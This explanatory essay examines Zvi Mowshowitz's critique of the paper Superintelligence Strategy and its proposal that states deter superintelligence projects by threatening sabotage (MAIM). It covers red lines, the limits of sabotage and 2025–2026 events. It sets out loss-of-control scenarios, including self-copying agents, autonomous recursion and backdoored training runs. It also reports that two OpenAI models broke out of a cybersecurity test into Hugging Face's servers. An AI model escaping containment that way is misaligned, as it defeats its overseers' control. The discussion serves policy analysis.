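# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Superintelligence Strategy and its proposal for deterrence by sabotage (MAIM)

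## What did Superintelligence Strategy propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a March 2025 paper on AI and national security by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its central idea is that rival states will deter each other from building it by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear reply.

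Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the paper the same month in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote that MAIM needs a good number of assumptions, and that if they held it would be a "very interesting, highly not crazy proposal". He doubted several of the assumptions but still wanted people to work through the idea, because superintelligence might arrive soon and governments need a realistic plan in case it does.

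### The threats, and three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors start from three dangers and give the most attention to competition between states. If AI comes to do most kinds of work, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economic power roughly as its workforce does now. Their military concern is "superweapons", such as cyberweapons or missile defences good enough to blunt a nuclear arsenal. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), his announcement of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Hendrycks granted that complete power over the world would probably require a way round MAD, and called that a high bar. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.) Six months later, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasised pace more than any single weapon, arguing that a state with far better AI would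 keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than its rivals could.

Terrorism is the next danger. A small group with capable AI might design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and much critical infrastructure runs on old software that nobody patches promptly.

Superintelligence Strategy also discusses loss of control, which could happen in several ways. People might gradually hand decisions to AI because anyone who refuses falls behind. Someone might release an AI agent that copies itself across the internet and gathers resources. Or a developer might begin what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors with hardly any human involvement. Mowshowitz uses the older name, recursive self-improvement. The paper distinguishes it from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do.

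Mowshowitz called this part of the paper "excellent given its brevity". He also accepted the link Superintelligence Strategy draws between the dangers: a government afraid of losing a race may start a recursion even when its own experts think the odds of keeping control are poor. But he wanted to extend the point to companies and individuals, who feel the same pressure as states, and he noted that some people would welcome a loss of control or badly underestimate the risk of one. This matters because the plan relies on governments deterring governments. Two American companies can push each other towards a recursion without any foreign rival, and both companies, or a government willing to restrain them, would then have to take a Chinese threat seriously.

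*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three existing strategies for dealing with AI. One is the hands-off strategy, in which governments put no restrictions on AI. According to the paper, nobody responsible for national security could take this seriously. Mowshowitz adds that it also makes no sense for anyone who wants humanity to survive.

Under a voluntary moratorium, developers everywhere stop at an agreed threshold. Mowshowitz thought this would be great if anyone could achieve it. But a state that can't verify that its rivals have stopped has every reason to suspect them, and some reason to cheat first.

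The monopoly strategy is for one state to reach superintelligence before anyone else and keep sole control of it, perhaps through a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In his LessWrong announcement, Hendrycks gave practical reasons why an American version would fail. Rivals could easily find and target its data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Serious protection against a superpower's spies would take so much time and money that the United States would lose ground in AI. Rivals would see the programme coming, treat it as a threat to their existence and respond. Mowshowitz agreed that racing ahead with no means of controlling the result is unwise, especially when it provokes a rival who had not been trying very hard. He disagreed with Superintelligence Strategy about how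 certain escalation was, because he was not convinced that China or anyone else would risk war in time.

### How MAIM works

The argument for MAIM, as the Center for AI Safety summarised it in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, begins with a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone, itself included, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. A Chinese general who dismisses the risk of runaway AI still has to fear a superintelligence that obeys the United States, and American promises of good behaviour won't reassure him. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about Russia. They add that a recursion, in which AI develops more capable AI, would give even a country's allies reason for alarm.

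Superintelligence Strategy argues that the physical facts of AI development in 2025 give rival states the means for sabotage as well as the motive. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The chips come through a fragile supply chain, and security at most laboratories is weak against a well-resourced intelligence service. A state could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take years and divert resources from building better AI, which makes it unattractive in the middle of a race.

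What would a worried rival actually do? Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps that a state can climb as far as it needs to:

- espionage, to learn what the other side is building
- covert sabotage of the project
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the infrastructure that supports them
- physical ("kinetic") attacks on data centres, up to missile strikes
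- broader hostilities, with threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Superintelligence Strategy calls any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missile strikes, a maiming attack. Starting with milder attacks matters because each step gives the target a chance to back down before the next and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. Mowshowitz doubts whether the milder measures work and whether the harsher ones can stay limited, and those doubts make up a large part of his critique.

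The last step in the argument is that a state pursuing superintelligence has to get past every capable rival, while only one rival needs to succeed. If three states each had an independent, even chance of stopping a project, it would survive one time in eight. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since a data centre that can withstand one country's hackers will probably withstand another's, so the rivals' real advantage is smaller. Still, those rivals could include countries that aren't contenders themselves. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a companion op-ed in TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt observed that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. A leader in that position has all the more reason to stop anyone else from getting it.

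If governments follow this reasoning, sabotage may never be necessary, because each will expect a bid for dominance to fail and so won't attempt one.

### How it differs from MAD

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is useful but limited. MAD relies on the victim of an attack having enough weapons left to destroy the attacker in retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on prevention. A rival acts before the project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. Hendrycks and Schmidt blurred this distinction in their TIME op-ed, where they wrote that a destabilising project must "provoke retaliation". By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the parallel with MAD a teaching device, and they thought the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme was a closer analogy.

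Some critics objected that a state might not know who had sabotaged its data centre. MAIM's proponents reply that this would ruin a system of retaliation but matters much less for MAIM. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, even if it could never prove who did it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier, applies two terms from deterrence theory to the proposal. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that an act will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that the act will leave it worse off even if it succeeds. MAD relies on punishment. Most of the MAIM ladder relies on denial, although the top rung also involves punishment because it includes threats to things other than AI. Strategists often regard denial as more stable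 and less escalatory, provided the threat to deny is believable.

MAIM's threat is weaker than MAD's, under which an attacker loses its cities. A state that ignores MAIM loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would have given up by obeying. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, and colleagues raised this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state bent on racing would still have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which leaves less for research, and would show its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is a fair reply, but it defends a weaker deterrent than MAD. A threat that slows a state down and reveals its intentions may be well worth having, even though it doesn't stop the state from racing.

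### Two claims

Mowshowitz noted that Superintelligence Strategy makes "two importantly distinct claims", and most of his critique depends on distinguishing them. The default claim is that MAIM already describes relations between AI powers, or soon will, without anyone having chosen it. The policy claim is that states should deliberately build a more stable form of MAIM.

Hendrycks and his colleagues state their claim that MAIM is the default at several different strengths. In the abstract, they write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". They write in the executive summary only that the world is approaching such a dynamic, and in an appendix answer, where they also deny advocating attacks, that MAIM may soon exist. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that they expected it to become the default as nations wake up to the possibility. The abstract's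 claim is about the present, and one could check it by looking at whether any government in March 2025 was holding back for fear of sabotage. The claim in TIME depends on governments waking up, which Mowshowitz was unwilling to take for granted.

Mowshowitz conceded that the default claim is trivially true in one sense, because MAD is still in force and a global nuclear war would certainly shut down everybody's AI projects. For the claim to be interesting, states must have some reliable way to stop a project by means well short of nuclear war.

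The policy claim is that governments should make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance and agree on which AI projects are acceptable and which are destabilising. They should put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people and is less likely to start a war. They should also open those data centres to inspection. Hendrycks suggested that AI systems could do some of the inspecting by reading a rival's code and reporting only whether it complies, so that neither side has to show its secrets to the other's experts. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the programme as a way of turning "unstructured preemption", their name for the default, into something more stable. They also recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a step towards dominance.

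Oscar Delaney made the same distinction as Mowshowitz in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the literature on MAIM. He calls the two claims descriptive and normative MAIM, and says that various responses to the paper have confused them. His policy lists show why that is a serious mistake. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race to superintelligence should want remote data centres and security short of the very highest level, so that foreign governments can see in and, if they must, interfere. Someone with the opposite preference should want hardened sites, training spread over many locations, and a public promise to retaliate hard against any saboteur. Both might agree completely that rivals will try sabotage. One can also think, as Mowshowitz more or less does, that MAIM is not the default but that governments should prepare the option of creating it.

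The two claims reinforce each other rhetorically. The LessWrong reader who recommended Hendrycks's announcement to the rest of the site liked its candour, but complained that the paper kept presenting outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable, as if trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some merit. Deterrence depends on what governments expect, so telling them that they already live under MAIM is one way to bring it about.

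### The rest of the plan, and its intended end

Superintelligence Strategy combines MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would stop terrorists and rogue states from getting AI chips and the weights of the most capable models, and from using AI in dangerous ways. Competitiveness would strengthen a country's own chip manufacturing, armed forces, laws and political stability.

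Superintelligence Strategy treats the standoff as temporary. Its conclusion looks ahead to a détente between the AI powers, followed by an intelligence recursion that proceeds slowly under the supervision of many states. Hendrycks and Khoja name the same process as a red line, a threshold that would provoke rivals to act, but a slower pace and shared supervision would change the incentives. A state that rushes a recursion alone has strong reasons to accept a high risk of losing control, and its rivals have strong reasons to stop it. With several governments watching and no race to win, the people in charge could pause when something looked wrong. Inspections that began as a way of deciding whether to sabotage a project could by then help enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja later gave deterrence the fairly modest purpose of holding off destabilising projects for some years, until states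 can move to an arrangement they can better verify.

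## Would a rival recognise a superintelligence project and move to stop it?

The threat of sabotage can't hold off a destabilising project, even for a few years, unless the people behind the project believe it. Mowshowitz thought this was a much more demanding condition than Superintelligence Strategy suggests. For MAIM to work, he argued, everyone must take superintelligence seriously, and everyone must also be confident that:

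- at least one other major player takes it seriously
- another state will escalate to stop an attempt to build it
- the escalation will either succeed or end in total war

This "essentially requires common knowledge", he wrote. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Suppose the United States is ahead in AI and China is the worried rival. The American project would go ahead in each of four cases. American leaders might regard superintelligence as science fiction, see their data centres as an ordinary industry and expect no attack. They might take superintelligence seriously but think Beijing doesn't, and so expect to finish before anyone there understands what is happening. They might think Beijing understands but expect it not to risk attacking a nuclear power. Or they might expect an attack and plan to withstand it.

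Mowshowitz called it a central failure mode that the threat is "real but not believed". A government's secret decision to bomb a rival's data centres cannot deter the rival until it finds out. If China means its threat but America doesn't believe it, America builds superintelligence, China attacks, and the two countries get the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They write that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge", and in a caption comparing MAIM with MAD they write that both can describe the situation between superpowers "once MAIM is common knowledge". This condition is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they say MAIM already describes the situation.

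### The record of preventive attacks

Mowshowitz doubts that states would act, mainly because they usually haven't. North Korea built a nuclear bomb because it gambled, correctly, that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it. He thinks the record of preemptive wars in other settings is even worse, with many failures to act and some mistaken attacks. He gives no example of a mistaken attack, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that turned out not to exist, is an obvious one.

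The historical cases in Superintelligence Strategy fit Mowshowitz's argument better than the paper's own. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people consider preventive attacks when a rival is about to become much stronger. But nobody launched either attack, and the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals.

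This is also why Mowshowitz found the paper's chart of outcomes "too pessimistic". The chart shows where an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the typical result is extreme escalation and the worst foreseeable one is everyone's death. On one path, China never sabotages the project and the United States keeps control of a recursion but gains little from it, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Mowshowitz doubted that China would risk war, and pointed out that even a successful strike doesn't automatically lead to escalation. If he is right, China's possible reluctance to strike weakens MAIM as a deterrent, though the chance that a strike would stay limited strengthens it somewhat, because a government can more believably threaten an attack that it expects to survive.

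A counterexample came three months after his review, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. The United States soon joined in. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Hendrycks and Khoja had this case in mind when they compared MAIM to America's "ongoing" preemption of Iran in September 2025.

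The strikes on Iran show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a technology before it is finished. They don't contradict Mowshowitz, who had only called such attacks rare, but they are a reason to be a little less confident that states will do nothing. Iran is still a poor comparison for China or the United States, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

It is also unclear whether the threat of force had worked. After years of threats and sabotage, Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons. A defender of MAIM could reply that Iran stopped short of building a bomb, perhaps partly out of fear. But the United States and Israel attacked it anyway, which gives the next government in that position less reason to stop short. A credible threat deters a state only if the state also believes that complying will prevent an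 attack.

Outsiders could also see far more in Iran than they can in an AI laboratory. Until the bombing, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had access to every declared nuclear site. They put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Even with this information, the agency and the attackers disagreed about what Iran was doing. Israel and the United States argued that it was getting too close to being able to make a weapon, while the agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

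Inspectors knew less about Iran's nuclear program after the strikes than before. A year later, they had no information about the uranium stockpile and could not carry out their monitoring duties, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). By then the United States and Israel were fighting Iran again. Five months into that second campaign, ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. In October, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war.

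### What would a rival look for?

Superintelligence is a harder goal to recognise than a nuclear bomb. Mowshowitz called it "a lot murkier" in its definition, threshold and implications. An intelligence chief would have to tell the head of government that a rival's next training run, which looks much like the last one, might be the one that leads to superintelligence, and then ask for permission to attack a nuclear power. Mowshowitz expected leaders to be strongly tempted to ignore the danger. Even if they accepted that there was some chance of disaster, they might think it too small to justify a major escalation.

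The physical signs of a project could also become harder to spot. In 2025 developers were making little effort to hide their work, and they needed large, obvious data centres. A state willing to sacrifice some efficiency could hide its work and use less conspicuous facilities. Mowshowitz concluded that governments that wanted AI projects to stay visible would have to take deliberate steps to ensure it.

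Jason Ross Arnold developed this worry in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a publication that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips, data centres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had spent so much less than their American competitors. It shows that a well-funded intelligence service can miss an important advance by its main rival, but it doesn't prove that a country could reach superintelligence unnoticed, because R1 wasn't a leap past everyone else.

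A government with poor information might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Or it might overlook a new architecture and fail to act in time. Arnold adds, more troublingly, that each side knows the other could make these mistakes. If Washington thinks Beijing will attack as soon as it suspects an American breakthrough, Washington has a reason to attack first, and Beijing can anticipate that.

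More spying would help, but only partly. An agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal what it has learned, so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. The target also has a reason to plant false information that makes its progress look slower than it is. Arnold thought American laboratories were easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies partly offset this by releasing their models openly.

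### Is a recursion a usable red line?

Hendrycks proposes an intelligence recursion as the red line, which is at least more specific than "superintelligence". Superintelligence Strategy gives the example of a single AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, thought this line came too late. A recursion might move too fast for a rival to detect it and respond in time. Even if it took months, waiting for AIs to start designing their successors means waiting until the last possible moment. A country could also cross the line gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Its developers could hand over a little more of their research to AI each month, without any month looking different enough from the one before to justify an attack.

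A government might set an earlier red line and object to any model that is able to do AI research on its own, whether or not anyone has used it for that. But a company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research as well. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after training, while a foreign government would have to judge the model's abilities from a distance.

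Abecassis also noticed that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept inspections, but a state would first need inspections to know whether a rival had crossed the line that triggers the threat.

Fully autonomous AI research is supposed to provoke sabotage, yet by late 2026 companies were publicly advertising it as a goal, apparently without worrying about this. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

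Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these objections in September 2025. They replied by name to Arnold, to Abecassis, to Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, and to a joint critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. They didn't name Mowshowitz, so they addressed his arguments only where other critics had made similar ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services hardly need an excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. Many American national security analysts already understood the case for MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it safest to assume that their Chinese counterparts do too. They add that if attacking a data centre still sounds outlandish, MAD would have sounded outlandish in 1930 too.

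They defend a recursion as a red line because most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line, though they concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) wouldn't work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no country has tested them by taking down the power grid. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks or, in the worst case, through early, mild sabotage that shows the other side it has gone too far.

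This is a good answer to anyone who demands a precise threshold. A state might hold back if it saw a decent chance of losing a project worth billions, even if it wasn't certain of an attack. It is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, who doubted that heads of government would give the order. The activity of spies and hackers is little evidence that they would. The power grid comparison has a similar weakness. Everyone can see when a grid goes down, and nobody doubts that the United States would respond somehow, so the only uncertainty is how much damage would trigger a response. With AI, a rival may be unsure whether anything has happened and whether anyone would respond at all.

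Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right, which supports their policy claim that governments should build something more stable. But it undercuts their claim that MAIM is the default. If poor visibility would drive states towards early or mistaken attacks, as they say, then the default is sabotage and possibly war, with little deterrence.

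### Putting numbers on it

Delaney tried to estimate how likely all this is. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads and China does the maiming, though he noted that the roles could change and that Russia might have more reason to attack than China. His estimate has three parts:

- **70%** that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power.
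- **60%** that China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, *given* that it expects disempowerment.
- **60%** that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war, *given* both of the above.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The events don't need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier events happening.

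Delaney's 60% for an effective attack combines the chance that China dares to attack with the chance that the attack works. If he thought an attack had an 80% chance of causing the six-month delay, his 60% would imply a 75% chance that China dares to try. Someone who put that second chance at 40% but agreed with him about everything else would get 32% for an effective attack, and about 13% overall.

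One reader who commented on Delaney's post put the chance of low-level sabotage at 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%. If delaying American AI by six months would take direct strikes, the calculation should use a figure closer to 20%. The table shows the result of using 20% and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Chance of an effective Chinese attack, if China expects disempowerment | China attacks and the US backs down | China attacks and the US does not back down |
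|---|---|---|
| 60% (Delaney) | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 8% | 6% |

On Delaney's figures, if China attacks effectively, there is a 40% chance that the United States refuses to back down, which could start a war. His 25% covers cases in which China actually attacks, whereas Superintelligence Strategy promises deterrence that would make an attack unnecessary. Delaney allows that an American government that foresaw all this might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

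The figures also affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard, so anything that makes America less likely to back down probably makes an attack less likely too. If both chances fell to 30%, the overall chance would be about 6%. None of these numbers is a measurement, but they show how much the case for MAIM depends on Chinese leaders' willingness to risk an attack, which Mowshowitz doubted most.

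### What governments believed in late 2026

During 2026 the Chinese authorities came closer to Mowshowitz's most basic requirement, which is to take superintelligence seriously. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The author warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Thibodeau cautioned that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Beijing's AI safety framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke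 (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

But a country can worry about AI without being willing to attack a rival's project. It would be hard to derive a policy of sabotage from Qiushi's short follow-up, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), which recommends that countries start with uncontroversial subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and build trust from there. It also opposes any country placing its own security above that of others.

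That July, according to OpenAI, two of its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This offers a small test of how a rival would react, because it was a minor version of the loss of control that is supposed to alarm one. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?*, published on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan (2026) blamed America's market-led approach and called for guardrails, clear limits on what AI agents may do, and faster governance. The article contains no threat against OpenAI or any other American developer.

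Chinese concern about AI may also differ from the kind MAIM relies on. Qing Yuan fears that humans will lose control of AI, which gives a state some reason to stop a reckless foreign project. Delaney's 70% is about a different fear, that an obedient American superintelligence would end China's standing as a great power. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies now expect AI that matches people but not yet AI that far surpasses them. A government that listens to these companies might well think it could stay close behind the United States.

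American officials sent mixed signals. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the opposing positions of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A believer in MAIM would worry that too large a lead might invite sabotage.

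Official use of the word "superintelligence" doesn't help a rival recognise such a project either. In September the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president who warns about super intelligence may just mean AI, and under this usage every developer would have crossed a red line at "super intelligence" years ago.

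At the same September summit, the two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, which MAIM's designers would want. They could use such channels to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate. Either government may already have secret plans for sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that spies are at work. But secret plans can't create the common knowledge that Hendrycks, Khoja and Mowshowitz all think deterrence needs.

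## Could sabotage stop the project without starting a war?

Even if both sides believe the threat, the side making it has to be able to carry it out. Mowshowitz thought that sabotage mild enough to stay limited might achieve too little to matter, while missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps even a "somewhat automatic" nuclear one. He asked whether there were any real options in between.

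### How much would limited sabotage achieve?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a well-resourced attacker could delay a project by some months. Mowshowitz wasn't confident of even that, and worried that a few months wouldn't matter much anyway.

One of his reasons is that developers save copies of a model throughout its training and track its performance closely. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis concluded that corrupting a training run destroys at most the progress since the last good copy, although the developers might take a while to notice the damage. He was also sceptical of malware that wrecks hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips are spread across many sites with different equipment and operators, and staff who spot an attack early can turn off the power.

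Mowshowitz also expected human saboteurs to become less useful as AIs do more of the work and check more of it for errors. That change was well under way by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. But relying on AIs also gives attackers a new target. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. If the American government couldn't trust its models, it would hesitate to use them for military purposes, which is how it is supposed to gain a decisive advantage. Backups don't help much, because nobody knows which copy is clean.

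Mowshowitz thought cyberattacks should also get harder once the targets adopt serious active defence, which means watching for intruders and responding during an attack. AI models became much better at hacking during 2026, so attackers have better tools than they had when he wrote. But he may still be right, because laboratories can also use models to look for intruders.

A few months' delay might not stop the project. If, for example, the leading country is six months ahead and an attack delays it by three months, it keeps half its lead and carries on. The attacker has already used its best surprise, and the next attack will probably be harder.

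A sustained campaign could do more. Suppose the leader loses one month's progress in every three to sabotage, while the rival works at full speed. A six-month lead then shrinks by a month each quarter and disappears after a year and a half. In that time the leader still completes a year's worth of normal progress, so if superintelligence was less than a year's work away, the leader gets there first. This also assumes that the leader doesn't sabotage the rival in return. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any exercise, though he admitted that his sample was small.

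Stealing a rival's model may be a better use of a spy than sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on one critique of the paper, pointed out that theft is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The spy doesn't have to break anything, and the victim can't recover its lead by restoring a backup. However, theft doesn't stop a reckless project from losing control of its AI, and it puts the same dangerous model in a second country's hands.

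### Attacking the buildings

Iran physically attacked data centres in March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with it again. Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. In July, Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main site in Bahrain and claimed to have destroyed it (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

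Six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

So physical attacks can put a site out of action for much longer than the few months Mowshowitz had in mind, but his point about backups was largely right. It would apply less to an AI developer than to a bank, which can rent space on somebody else's servers. A developer whose largest data centre has burned down may still have its model, but to train the next one it needs an equally large collection of specialised chips, and few companies have one to spare.

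The strikes are much weaker evidence about escalation, because Iran was already at war, has no nuclear weapons, and hit an American company's property in the Gulf. If China attacked data centres in Texas in peacetime, a nuclear power would be striking American soil.

The attack would also have to be large. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM could answer that an attacker needn't hit hundreds, because only a few sites are big enough to train a leading model. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer can rebuild a site, move its training run elsewhere or split the run between several locations, all of which add targets. Mowshowitz remarks that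 a successful strike doesn't automatically lead to escalation, and that might hold for a strike on one building, but destroying enough buildings to stop a determined superpower would probably start a war.

Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks includes some candidates for the middle ground that Mowshowitz was looking for. China could secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the power grid. Such attacks are deniable and kill few people, but a company can usually repair a cable quickly. Near the other end of the list, China could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that could ruin electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. Across the list, attacks that do more lasting damage generally carry a greater risk of war.

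Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim's threats could deter the saboteur. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use such American threats to show that deterrence can work without a precise red line. But a Chinese leader considering a cyberattack on an American AI project has to take the same threats seriously, and may prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

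### Could a developer protect itself?

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats serious protection as impractical. It estimates that underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and that the total cost would be several hundred billion dollars.

The cost of building underground looks less prohibitive than it did in March 2025. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to Haranas. The delay is a stronger argument against it. If an ordinary site took two years, an underground one would take six to ten, and a developer might finish long after the race was over. Some governments may build underground anyway. By September 2026 the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

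A developer also has cheaper ways to make sabotage less effective, such as spare capacity and better network security. Mazarr wants the United States to adopt these as national policy. He argues that it should hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure and formally promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry as a way to prevent conflict. These RAND researchers recommend roughly what MAIM's proponents want states to avoid.

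The disagreement comes from different expectations about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment lets one country dominate the rest. In that case protected data centres are reassuring, because neither side can gain by striking first. He thinks this is what kept the nuclear peace, and that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD by making the threat of a first strike permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a rival should fear a project that nobody can sabotage, and its best time to attack is before the protections are built.

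### Is losing the project enough of a penalty?

Doubts about sabotage strengthen the objection, raised by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND and shared by Abecassis, that defying MAIM costs little more than obeying it. Some simple arithmetic shows its force. Let G be the value a government places on getting superintelligence, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and c any cost of trying and being sabotaged beyond the loss of the project itself. If giving up counts as zero, trying is the better bet whenever

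(1 − s) × G > c

If sabotage works nine times out of ten, the government should still attempt the project unless the extra losses from trying, c, exceed a tenth of what it would gain by succeeding. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes that gain as something close to permanent dominance, so even a tenth of it would be enormous. Abecassis concluded that MAIM would probably have to threaten things other than AI. This would make c much larger, but it would also bring back the risk of war that limited sabotage was meant to avoid.

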